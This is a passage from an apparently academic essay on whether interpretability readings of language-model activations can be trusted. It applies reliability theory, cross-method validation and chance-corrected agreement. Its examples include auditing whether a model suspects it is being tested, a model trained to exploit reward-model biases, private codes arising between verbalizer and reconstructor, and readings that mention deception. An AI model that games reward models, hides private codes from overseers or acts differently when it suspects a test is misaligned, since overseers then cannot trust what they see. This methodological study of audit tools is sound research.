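Suppose the target model does not suspect a test, so *t* is 0, but *q* is 0.9. The random error in an average over *n* readings is typically about √(q(1 − q)/n), which is 0.095 for ten readings and 0.0095 for a thousand. The average therefore settles at 0.9, although the truth is 0. If the target model did suspect a test and *q* were again 0.9, the average would also settle at 0.9, so a thousand readings would look the same in both cases.

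The same thing happens with questions that have many possible answers. Suppose a model's secret word is "moon", and an oracle answers "password" with probability 0.5, "moon" with probability 0.3, and other words otherwise. A single answer is right 30 percent of the time, but "moon" outnumbers "password" in only about 18 percent of samples of ten answers and about 1 percent of samples of a hundred. Resampling gives a better estimate of the oracle's own distribution of answers. With enough samples, the most frequent answer will almost certainly be the oracle's most probable one, which in this example is wrong.

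### The square-root bound

Spearman also saw that random error weakens correlations. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two quantities have no linear relation. Suppose an auditor takes one reading for each of several hundred activations and scores it for how strongly it suggests that the model suspects a test. Write each score as X = T + E, where *T* is the part that would come back on every repetition and *E* is random error. The auditor then repeats the whole exercise with fresh draws and gets a second set of scores, X′ = T + E′. Because *E* and *E′* are unrelated to *T* and to each other, the covariance of the two sets is simply the variance of *T*. The correlation between the two sets is the reliability:

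ρ = Var(T) / Var(X)

Now take any criterion *Y*, such as the target model's actual degree of suspicion. The random error is unrelated to *Y* too, so only *T* contributes to the covariance between the scores and the criterion. Writing σ for a standard deviation,

corr(X, Y) = Cov(T, Y) / (σ_X · σ_Y) = corr(T, Y) · σ_T / σ_X = corr(T, Y) · √ρ

No correlation exceeds 1, so the scores cannot correlate with any criterion more strongly than √ρ. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* proves the more general result that the observed correlation is also smaller than the true one when both quantities contain errors.

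High reliability allows the scores to correlate strongly with the target model's suspicion but doesn't guarantee that they do. If the reliability is 0.81, the cap on the correlation is √0.81, or 0.9. The scores reach it only if *T* correlates perfectly with suspicion. If *T* correlates with suspicion at 0.5, the scores correlate with it at 0.45. If *T* reflects something unrelated to suspicion, such as prompt length, the correlation is 0, even though the reliability is still 0.81.

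Averaging several readings of each activation raises the reliability by a rule that Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

ρₙ = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Suppose a single reading has a reliability of 0.4 and *T* has a correlation of 0.3 with the truth. One reading per activation then has a correlation of 0.19 with the truth. Averaging ten readings raises the reliability to 0.87 and the correlation to 0.28. Averaging a hundred raises the reliability to 0.99, but the correlation stays just below 0.3, which is its limit. Most of the possible gain comes from the first ten readings, and a large improvement beyond that would require a better reader.

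Test theorists call *T* the "true score", a name that is easy to misunderstand. The true score is the average that endless repetitions would produce, so it includes any systematic error. The bathroom scale's true scores, for example, are all two kilograms too high. For the single claim above, the true score is *q*, not *t*. Novick (1965), in *The Axioms and Principal Results of Classical Test Theory*, derived the theory's axioms from a sampling rule and the assumption that scores have finite variance, without requiring the instrument to be unbiased.

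Whether an influence counts as systematic also depends on what the researcher repeats. As Traub recounts, the psychologist Truman Kelley objected in 1923 to estimating reliability by giving people the same test twice. He wanted two comparable tests with items different enough that people would not carry errors from one to the other by memory. A reader has no memory of its previous run, so the random draws are independent. But the second run uses the same weights, so any peculiarity of those weights goes into *T* and counts as reliability. If the auditor repeated the exercise with a reader trained from another seed, the first reader's peculiarities would count as error, and the reliability estimate would be lower and more realistic.

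### What repeating a test leaves open

Reliability does not establish what Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called construct validity, which is how far a test measures the attribute its users have in mind when no available criterion fully defines that attribute. In their example, test scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Someone proposes that the test measures proneness to anxiety, but it might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too.

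Giving the same students the test again would not help show whether it measures anxiety or ambition, because both explanations predict the same scores. The test's correlations with other measures do help. In the example, it also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety fits that pattern much better than ambition does.

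Cronbach and Meehl warn that "high internal consistency may lower validity". They cite a test of reasoning on which some people tended to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true" whatever the question was. Such a habit makes a person's answers more consistent but doesn't show how well the person reasons. An NLA that described every unusual prompt as a test would have the same defect, and this habit would make its readings agree more. Cronbach and Meehl consider a retest more useful if the experimenter first changes something that ought to change the score.

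Researchers can also be unsure what a true explanation must get right. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, studied explanations that list the parts of an input behind a model's output. Such an explanation is sufficient if the model still gives its output when it receives only the listed parts, and comprehensive if removing those parts reduces support for the output. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant who has a low income and several missed payments, either of which would have been enough. An explanation that lists only the income is sufficient but not comprehensive. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, even perfectly reliable results on both criteria would not settle which one sets the right requirement.

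Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes three kinds of reliability in content analysis, the systematic sorting of texts into categories. Stability means one coder gives the same answers when sorting the same documents again. Replicability means different coders, working separately from the same written instructions, give the same answers. Accuracy means the answers match a trusted standard. He ranks accuracy as the strongest evidence and stability, which is what resampling a reader measures, as the weakest.

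Replicability is a reason for some trust. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) hold in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* that the more observers agree, and the more items they judge, the more confident a researcher can be that other observers would produce the same data. But this requires the observers to be independent. Krippendorff warns that agreement comes out "deceptively higher" when a researcher recruits close acquaintances as coders or lets them settle doubtful cases by discussion. Two samples from one reader have far more in common than two acquaintances do, so they are even less independent.

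### A ceiling without a floor

Low agreement still has something definite to show. Take a question with exactly one right answer, and let *p* be the share of readings of an activation that give it. Two readings match if both are right or if both give the same wrong answer. The chance that both are right is p², so the chance *A* that two readings match is at least p². It follows that

p ≤ √A

If two readings match only 4 percent of the time, at most 20 percent of readings can be right. This limit holds whatever kind of mistakes the reader makes. High agreement doesn't set a similar minimum, because readings that all give the same answer can all be right or all be wrong. Low agreement is therefore stronger evidence against a reading than high agreement is for it.

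The lack of a guaranteed minimum accuracy also undermines the strongest version of the first position, which would infer from 82 percent agreement on yes-or-no questions that a reader is right 90 percent of the time. On a single activation, 82 percent agreement means that the reader gives one answer 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, but the more frequent answer could be wrong. If it is right for half of the activations and wrong for the other half, the reader still agrees with itself 82 percent of the time on each activation, but its overall accuracy is 50 percent, the same as random guessing.

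The ceiling applies to individual readings, and the most frequent answer can be right even when most readings are wrong. If three readings in ten give "moon" and the other seven all differ from one another, "moon" may well be the secret word. The secret-word experiments also showed that low agreement doesn't mean the activation lacks the information. But low agreement does justify distrusting any single reading, including a vivid one that ends up in an audit report.

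### When a reader can disagree with itself and be right

The ceiling holds only if there is one right answer, and an activation often has several. Some readings differ only in wording. "A legal dialogue" and "an exchange in court" are the same claim, and a coder can put them in one category. Others differ because the activation encodes several things at once and a short reading mentions only some of them.

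Suppose an activation encodes five topics, and each reading names one of them at random. Every reading is right, but two of them match only 20 percent of the time. With *m* right answers, the chance of a match is smallest when the correct readings are spread evenly over all of them, and the ceiling becomes

p ≤ √(m · A)

With *m* = 5 and *A* = 0.2 this gives 1, so low agreement is no longer evidence of a problem. A reader that named the same topic ten times would agree with itself more but describe the activation less well. Cronbach and Meehl observed that whether a test's stability supports an interpretation depends on the theory of what the test measures.

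Part of the problem disappears with a better way of counting. *Measuring the Reliability of Qualitative Text Analysis Data* introduced a tool for texts that carry more than one interpretation. In the version that Krippendorff describes, coders can attach a set of labels to each passage, and the disagreement between two sets *C* and *K* is

(|C| + |K| − 2|C ∩ K|) / (|C| + |K|)

where |C| is the number of labels in *C* and C ∩ K contains the labels that appear in both. Suppose one reading yields the labels "law", "dialogue" and "fiction", and another yields "law", "dialogue" and "journalism". Their disagreement is (3 + 3 − 4)/6, or one third. A rule that demanded identical sets would have treated them as disagreeing completely.

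Overlap between sets still does not show whether readings vary because the activation is rich or because the reader is noisy. *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* proposes a way to make this distinction for human coders. It argues that some disagreement about how to classify a text reflects real ambiguity in the text, and that such valid disagreement is replicable. If six coders in ten take a remark as sarcastic, and a new group of ten splits the same way, the remark itself is probably ambiguous.

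That test fails for a resampled reader. Its weights and the activation are fixed, so the probability of each answer is fixed too. Any large set of readings will therefore reproduce the same split, even if the answers are invented, such as "Judge Harris" in 60 percent of readings and "Judge Lewis" in 40 percent. A replicable split would be informative only if a different reader also produced it. An auditor could also ask an oracle about each topic separately. Consistent "yes" answers for several topics would suggest that each free reading had reported one of several real contents, although naming a topic in the question can itself prompt the answer.

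The exception is therefore valid but hard to use. It excuses low agreement when there are independent grounds for thinking that the activation encodes several things, such as a passage that plainly covers several topics. Without such grounds, an auditor could excuse any unreliable reader by assuming that the activation was rich. The exception also doesn't help with claims that contradict each other. If half the readings indicate that the model believes a statement and half that it doesn't, the activation might encode both possibilities, but then each reading is wrong to give only one as the model's belief.

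### Identifying an activation and explaining it

A reading may also correctly identify the activation it came from but be wrong about what that activation does, as Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They imagine a reading with two clauses. According to the first, the activation responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", and according to the second, the model is choosing a gentler way to give bad news. The first clause identifies the activation and may be all that the reconstructor needs. The second is about the activation's role in the model. If the second clause adds nothing to the reconstruction, deleting it does not make the reconstruction worse. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the user's social class, makes the reconstruction worse only to the extent that the new words shift the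 rebuilt vector.

Šekrst and Geld consider the obvious objection that claims about what a model is doing can affect the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found readings in which Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed the word to "mouse" and reconstructed a vector from each version. Adding the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation made it end the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld reply that the reconstruction score depends on where a word moves the vector, and that only the experiment on the model's behaviour showed what the activation did.

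They also point to an experiment in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from readings. Deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim related to the passage raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. This pattern would be expected if reconstruction improves as claims get closer to the right content, and truth helps only because true claims are usually closest. The experiment supports this account, although the trends were noisy. It does not show how often claims about a model's processing are false, because all the deleted claims concerned the input text.

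Šekrst and Geld write about reconstruction, not repeated readings, so applying their argument to agreement is an inference. Agreement is in one respect the weaker check, because it compares texts only with each other, whereas reconstruction compares a text with the activation, at least indirectly. A reader that ignored the activation and always wrote the same sentence would have perfect agreement and a very poor reconstruction score.

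Agreement can rule out chance as the source of a characterizing clause, but it cannot show whether the clause comes from the activation or from a habit the verbalizer learned in training. A clause that made no difference to the reward could vary freely from one reading to the next, as invented names often do. If ten readings out of ten mention softening bad news, something must be keeping that clause in place. It could be the activation, but it could equally be the verbalizer's training, which began with Claude's guesses and then penalized straying far from them. A verbalizer that had often seen apologetic words paired with a remark about softening bad news would add that remark every time, whether or not it was true of the target model.

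Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a measure of whether Claude suspects a test moved as expected when they made prompts more realistic or steered the model towards or away from suspicion. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in the model varies with whether it is being tested or in real use. But a state that encoded only how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way. If the verbalizer habitually described that state as a belief about being tested, every reading would give the same false description.

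Šekrst and Geld suggest a check that could distinguish the cases. An auditor edits the characterizing clause and reconstructs a vector from each version. If the vector stays the same, the reconstruction score doesn't support the clause. If it changes, the auditor adds the difference to the model's activation and checks whether the model behaves as the edited clause predicts. This takes more work than drawing ten more readings, but it could produce evidence against the claim.

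### What calibration adds

Reliability still matters. The square-root bound shows that an unreliable reader cannot be a good guide to anything, so measuring agreement is an easy way to reject bad readers early. People who trust agreement can also point to evidence from practice. In the secret-word experiments, Torrielli and colleagues found that answers with more agreement were more often right, and Bauer and colleagues' filter doubled the share of correct answers, although systematic error could have prevented both results.

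The reply is correct and compatible with the bound. The bound leaves corr(T, Y) unknown, but a calibration study can estimate that kind of relation by comparing readings with known answers. The result applies to agreement on a new question if the reader's systematic errors are about as common there. The strict form of the second position, that agreement never counts towards truth, is therefore too strong. Agreement can count, but only because earlier readings were checked against known answers. The defensible form is that agreement has no fixed evidential value of its own, so ten matching readings mean little until someone has established how often such readings are right on similar questions.

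People can also come to trust an instrument over the standard they first used to check it. Cronbach and Meehl give the thermometer as an example. People first accepted it because the mercury rose when things felt hotter, and today they trust it over their own sense of heat. Agreement between observers was one reason for the change. The thermometer also made other measurements more regular, such as the melting points of different samples of the same material, and the kinetic theory of heat eventually explained why mercury expands. For readings of activations, success with secret words is the counterpart to the first step. For a claim that a model suspects a test, the best available counterparts to the later steps are experiments that change the prompt or the activation and check whether the readings and the model's behaviour change together.

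## The case for agreement between different methods

An auditor with ten matching readings can draw an eleventh or check the claim by a different method. According to the third position, the different method usually provides stronger evidence, because agreement counts in proportion to how much the methods differ.

A second reading adds as much evidence as the first only if its mistakes are unrelated to the first reading's mistakes. Suppose a reader makes a certain claim for 80 percent of the activations where it is true and 20 percent of those where it is false. One reading that contains the claim then multiplies the odds that it is true by 4. Let *g* be the probability that a second reading repeats the claim when it is false, and suppose it repeats a true claim 80 percent of the time. A second reading that repeats the claim then multiplies the odds by 0.8/*g*. If *g* is 0.2, a claim that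 started at even odds has a 94 percent probability of being true after both readings. If *g* is 0.8, the second reading adds nothing and the probability stays at 80 percent. Resampling a reader that has a systematic error gives a high *g*, while according to the third position, a sufficiently different method gives a low one.

### Similar and dissimilar methods

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) put reliability and validity on a single scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait with methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement when the methods are as different as possible. Most real comparisons fall between these extremes, because methods can be more or less independent.

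Campbell and Fiske argued that every test score reflects both a trait and a method. A questionnaire about anxiety measures anxiety, but also how a person tends to answer questionnaires. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure at least two traits with at least two methods. The table below gives correlations from two of the data sets they collected. In one, schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy and honesty, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. In the other, people took verbal and picture tests of their knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts.

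| Comparison | Courtesy and honesty | Mechanical and electrical facts |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, same method | 0.82 and 0.80 (classmates); 0.28 and 0.38 (word test) | 0.89 and 0.71 (verbal); 0.82 and 0.67 (pictures) |
| Same trait, different methods | 0.13 and 0.12 | 0.61 and 0.51 |
| Different traits, same method | 0.74 (classmates); 0.27 (word test) | 0.63 (verbal); 0.64 (pictures) |
| Different traits, different methods | 0.14 and 0.06 | 0.49 and 0.45 |

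Convergent validity means that different methods agree about the same trait, so their correlation should be well above zero. Discriminant validity means that the methods distinguish one trait from another. Measures of courtesy from two different methods should therefore correlate more strongly with each other than a measure of courtesy does with a measure of honesty, ideally even when the courtesy and honesty measures share a method.

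The measures of courtesy fail both tests. The classmates' ratings were reliable, at 0.82, but they correlated only 0.13 with the word test's measure of courtesy and 0.74 with the same classmates' ratings of honesty. The children were probably rating a general impression of each other, which psychologists call a halo effect, and asking them again would have produced much the same ratings. The word test's reliability was only 0.28, which weakens any correlation with it. But the two reliabilities still allow a correlation of up to √(0.82 × 0.28), or 0.48, so noise alone doesn't explain the 0.13.

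The factual tests do better. The two measures of mechanical knowledge correlate at 0.61, above the 0.49 and 0.45 between different subjects tested in different ways but slightly below the 0.63 between different subjects tested with verbal questions. The form of the question therefore mattered about as much as the subject. The correlations of 0.49 and 0.45 could reflect either a general technical ability or something the two tests shared, such as multiple-choice questions and the same kind of answer sheet. Campbell and Fiske thought that only more dissimilar methods could settle which.

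The same table would work for readers. An auditor could score several hundred activations for "is fiction" and "concerns the law", once from NLA readings and once with probes. Suppose the NLA tended to describe courtroom novels. Its fiction and law scores would then be correlated, and its fiction scores might match the probes' law scores almost as well as the probes' fiction scores. The full table would reveal this tendency, which a single correlation between the two measures of fiction would miss.

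Such a table can only show that a measure differs from the other traits in the table. An auditor who wants to know whether a reader detects a suspicion of being tested, or only an artificial-looking prompt, would have to measure both.

### Agreement from a hidden common assumption

Methods can look more independent than they are. Campbell and Fiske analysed ratings of 124 trainee clinical psychologists by the trainees themselves, by three teammates who had lived with them for six days, and by the assessment staff. For assertiveness, the staff's ratings correlated at 0.71 with the teammates' ratings, which correlated at only 0.46 with the trainees' own. But the staff had seen the teammates' ratings before making theirs. Both groups were also rating someone else and combined the views of three people, so it isn't clear how much of the higher correlation came from copying.

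The philosopher William Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of reaching it. Such agreement is attractive as evidence because if each of three independent methods has a 10 percent chance of failing, all three fail together only once in a thousand times. Robustness analysis also requires a researcher to find the conditions under which the result holds and explain any cases where it doesn't. A researcher who only counts agreeing methods skips this work, which is the part of the analysis most likely to reveal that the methods are not independent.

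Wimsatt's main example of false robustness comes from work on group selection, the idea that natural selection can act between groups as well as between individuals. Almost all the mathematical models predicted that group selection would rarely matter in nature. But when the biologist Michael Wade tested it in populations of flour beetles, he found that it could overcome individual selection acting in the opposite direction.

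This surprising result led Wade to examine twelve of the models more closely, and he found five simplifying assumptions that many of them shared. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they produce new groups. Every model relied on at least three of the assumptions, and five models relied on all of them. Each assumption was biologically wrong and made group selection look weaker. The modellers had not set out to make it look weak, since some of them were sympathetic to it. A thirteenth model with the same assumptions would have increased the agreement without adding evidence. The beetle experiment could expose the error because it did not depend on the assumptions.

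Philosophers disagree about how methods must differ for their agreement to count as evidence. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, criticises an argument for trusting agreement among models because it requires a kind of probabilistic independence that the models cannot have. Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, argues that probabilistic independence is the wrong way to define the difference. He prefers a definition based on elimination, in which a new method adds support if it can rule out a competing explanation of the earlier results.

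This standard is practical because people can list the ways a repeated claim might be false, even though nobody knows the value of *g* for two interpretability tools. Resampling rules out a lucky draw. Training a new reader, replacing the reconstructor and experimenting on the target model can each rule out a source of error that resampling cannot.

### A new training run

A claim might recur because of an accident in one reader's training, and a second reader trained from another seed can rule this out. Researchers have studied agreement across seeds in detail for another interpretability tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE approximates an activation as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

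ĥ = b + f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …

Each direction *aᵢ* is called a feature, *fᵢ* is its weight and *b* is a constant vector. Training rewards good reconstruction while keeping nearly all the weights at zero. People then label a feature by reading the passages where its weight is high.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. An SAE's features have no fixed order, so they paired each feature in one dictionary with its best match in the other. They counted a feature as shared if the cosine similarity between the paired directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The two SAEs shared 42 percent of their features for the small model Pythia-160M, and 30 percent for the larger Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 features. Even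 among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

Features shared by more runs had more accurate labels on average, which supports the use of seed agreement. But some features that did not recur also had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 when tested on predicting where the feature was active. Its closest partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of words. Someone using only the first SAE would have had a precise, well-tested label and no sign that a second run would miss the feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activations but does not provide a list of the features the model truly uses.

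Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that researchers can make SAEs much more consistent and should treat consistency as a priority. They pair the features of two runs and report the average similarity, which reached about 0.80 on a language model's activations with TopK, a design that keeps only the *k* largest weights. The average can be high even when many features fall below a cut-off, so this figure does not directly contradict the 30 and 42 percent.

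Song and colleagues' best evidence comes from artificial data. They built vectors from 16 known features, with at most three active at a time, so they could measure both how closely runs with different seeds agreed and how well each run recovered the true features. The two measures rose together during training and ended at similar values. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 for recovering the true features, and standard SAEs scored 0.63. In this setting, agreement between seeds is a good proxy for recovery of the true features.

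The artificial vectors were sparse sums of directions, as an SAE assumes, and the TopK SAEs had the right number of features and the right *k*. Real activations may not have this structure, and then all the SAEs would share a false assumption, as the models of group selection did. SAEs can even produce plausible features for networks with random weights. Results on artificial data also don't always carry over to real activations. TopK was the more consistent design in that test, but Paulo and Belrose found it less consistent than the standard design on real activations.

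Features that recur across runs seem to matter more to the target model. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs, under a looser matching rule than Paulo and Belrose's. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing a set of stable features damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to spelling and punctuation, while the stable ones more often responded to phrases and meanings.

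Few of the unstable features recurred individually, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not simply mistakes. Similarly, two surveyors could map the same field, one measuring distances to the north and east and the other to the north-east and north-west. They would share no axis, but both could locate every tree correctly. A rule that accepted only what recurred would reject both maps. Agreement across seeds is therefore stronger evidence that a feature is important than disagreement is evidence that it is wrong.

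A new seed changes less for an NLA than for an SAE. An SAE starts from random weights, which change with the seed, whereas two NLAs start from the same target model and the same summaries. If two NLAs agree on a claim, it is less likely to be an accident of one run, but both could have learned the same habit from the summaries.

### A new reconstructor

A good reconstruction is a kind of agreement, because the verbalizer and the reconstructor must use words the same way. But because they train together, they could both learn the same private meaning for a word. Denamganaï gave the hypothetical example of an NLA that writes "mouse" for "rabbit", and Dingeto found that such private codes arise in practice.

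Dingeto uses small models trained on artificial stories, for which the truth is known exactly. Each story in the first set has a character, a place and an object, followed later by an activity and an ending. The NLA receives an activation taken after the object but before the activity, so the activation can't contain the last two. To test whether the reconstruction depends on a stated word, Dingeto replaces the word with another of the same type and measures how much the reconstruction score falls. The score is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

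In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The reading placed her at a market with a mirror and still scored 0.94. Replacing "market" lowered the score by 0.10 and replacing "mirror" lowered it by 0.11, but replacing the correct name "Mia" lowered it by only 0.01. The reading also included a false claim that Mia would go on to paint. The activation held no information about this, but replacing "paint" lowered the score by 0.14. The reconstructor was apparently using these false words as signals for something else in the activation.

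In all five runs of standard training, three with these stories and two with a second set about a marketplace, the reconstruction depended on some false wording. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output. Where the codes occurred, the share of words on which the reconstruction depended fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. The true claims kept their effect, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse at reconstruction. Another reconstructor, trained on differently worded descriptions, gave nearly the same results.

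Resampling could not have revealed this, because a consistent code appears in every reading. An independent reconstructor does reveal it, because nothing leads it to connect "market" with a forest.

These results come mostly from tiny models and stories with fixed templates. Dingeto attributes the unsupported details from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA mainly to information missing from the activation rather than to a code. But on Pythia-160M, which was trained on ordinary text, the reconstruction depended on 48 percent of the words in an NLA's output, although only 6 percent of those words were true. Larger models may therefore have the same problem to some extent.

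Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their NLAs by paraphrasing readings, reordering their points and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order. But a French translation of "market" still means "market", so the test could miss a code in which one concept consistently stands for another. Replacing the reconstructor is a better test for such a code.

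### Evidence from outside the reader

A new reconstructor still comes from the same kind of system. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues went further in their case studies by comparing readings with the target model's behaviour and training data, and with results from a different interpretability method.

The rhyme experiment is a test of behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in a reading, and added the resulting vector only at the line break. This changed Claude's rhyme about half the time. When they added the vector strongly enough, Claude stopped ending its line with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", although some completions were garbled.

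The experiment uses the reconstructor that trained with the verbalizer, so it isn't fully independent of the NLA. But the result comes from the target model, which took no part in that training. If the NLA had used "rabbit" to mean "mouse" and "mouse" to mean "rabbit", the edit would have pushed the model towards "rabbit". The experiment therefore rules out that particular code.

It is weaker evidence that the model had planned to use "rabbit". A vector related to mice might make the word "mouse" more likely whatever the model had planned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognised this problem and ran another experiment in which the edit didn't include the expected answer. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the readings and adding the resulting vector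 made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. This is better evidence that the readings captured something the model was using, though the setup was fragile and did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

When the researchers replaced the activation with the edited reconstruction instead of adding a difference, the rhyme in Opus 4.6 did not change. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where they used an NLA trained on the layer where earlier work had located the plan. An intervention may therefore fail because the researchers chose the wrong layer, even if the reading is correct.

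When the rigged tool returned 492 instead of 491, the readings suggested that Opus 4.6 had already worked out the answer and relied on that instead of the tool's result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model processed the original problem. It influenced the answer more than the competing feature for numbers ending in 92, which came from the tool's result.

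An attribution graph has no verbalizer, so it can't reproduce a phrase that the verbalizer learned from Claude's summaries. Its agreement with the readings is good evidence that the model calculated the answer in advance. But confirming one claim in a reading with a different method doesn't confirm the reading's other claims. These readings also mentioned deception, which the graph's features for final digits neither support nor contradict.

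The most independent check comes from the case of the unexpected foreign languages. The readings led the researchers to suspect that the training data contained mismatched prompts and answers, and they found them there. Those files existed before anyone trained the NLA, so no habit of the verbalizer could have produced them. The researchers also changed "vodka" to "champagne" in the prompt that had received a Russian answer, and the model still replied in Russian. This fitted the readings, which had mentioned Russian before "vodka" appeared.

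The training data strongly support the explanation of the behaviour. They are weaker evidence for another claim in the readings, that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, because a model trained on mismatched pairs might learn to predict the language of the answer without representing anything about the user. These are selected cases, so they show that readings can lead to discoveries that hold up, but not how often this happens.

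### Shared origins and conflicting results

Methods that look different can share an origin. The NLA and the activation oracle both start from the target model, and an SAE learns from the same activations. Language models often write the labels for SAE features, and Claude wrote the summaries for the NLA's warm start. If these models tend to describe a certain kind of text in the same mistaken way, the mistake could appear in several tools.

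Agreement can also come from comparing claims too broadly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report strong agreement between their readings and SAE features, even though the readings contain many false claims about the text. They point out that readings are often more specific than the concepts that features capture. A feature for Korean history would support a reading about the Joseon dynasty even if the reading named the wrong king. A useful control would compare each reading with the features of a different activation on a similar subject. If the agreement were just as strong, it would show only that both methods had detected the general topic.

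Requiring different methods to agree can also lead an auditor to reject a true claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested auditing agents on a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. SAE features revealed individual biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but not the general idea of exploiting a reward model. NLA readings correctly revealed that idea, so an auditor who accepted only what both tools showed would have missed the cause of the behaviour.

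The NLA may have succeeded partly because it was less independent of the altered model than the SAE was. It started as a copy of that model, so its weights already contained what the model had learned about reward models. The SAE was trained only on general text, where the idea was rare. A reader closely related to its target can therefore have information that a more distant method lacks, though it can also make errors that a more distant method would avoid.

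When two methods disagree, the disagreement does not show which is wrong. Campbell and Fiske list several possibilities: neither method may measure the trait, only one may do so, or the trait may not be a single thing. If NLA readings describe an intention to deceive but no SAE feature for deception is active, the readings may be false, or the SAE may have missed a feature that one trained with another seed would have found. "Intention to deceive" may also combine several states, such as knowing that a statement is false and aiming to mislead, with each method detecting a different one.

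Readings can also differ between layers. In the same altered Haiku model, NLA readings from a layer just before the middle mentioned reward models, while those from a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned only the specific biases. Earlier research had found the same difference between layers using SAE features, so both sets of readings may have been accurate. To settle such a conflict, an auditor needs evidence independent of both readers, such as a model with a known secret or an intervention for which the two readings predict different behaviour.

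## How much agreement chance alone would produce

All three positions depend on counting how often readings, coders or methods agree, and some agreement would occur even if nobody looked at the evidence. Suppose two coders sort 100 readings into those that mention being tested and those that don't, without opening any of them. Each writes "no" at random 90 percent of the time and "yes" the rest. They will agree on "no" for about 81 readings and on "yes" for about one, so they will agree about 82 percent of the time. Real coders who reach 82 percent agreement with the same proportions of "yes" and "no" have done no better than chance.

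### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed what became the usual correction in 1960. Let *a* be the number of readings that both coders mark "yes", *b* the number that only the first coder marks "yes", *c* the number that only the second does, and *d* the number that both mark "no". With *N* readings in total, the observed agreement is

Pₒ = (a + d) / N

The first coder says "yes" for a share y₁ = (a + b)/N of the readings, and the second for a share y₂ = (a + c)/N. If their answers had nothing to do with each other, they would still agree at the rate

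Pₑ = y₁y₂ + (1 − y₁)(1 − y₂)

Kappa is the agreement beyond this rate, as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance rate and negative for agreement below that rate. For the two coders who open nothing, Pₒ and Pₑ are both 0.82, so kappa is 0.

Xie's *Agree or Disagree?* reports that more than 3,300 articles cited Cohen's paper between 1994 and 2009. Many researchers interpret kappa using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Other scales have different cut-offs, and on one, anything below 0.40 is "poor".

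### Two paradoxes

In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti showed that two pairs of coders can have the same agreement rate but very different kappas. In each row of this table, two coders sort 100 items.

| Case | Both "yes" | Only first "yes" | Only second "yes" | Both "no" | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 85% | 0.70 |
| Mostly "yes" | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 85% | 0.32 |
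| Similar rates | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 0.13 |
| Different rates | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 60% | 0.26 |

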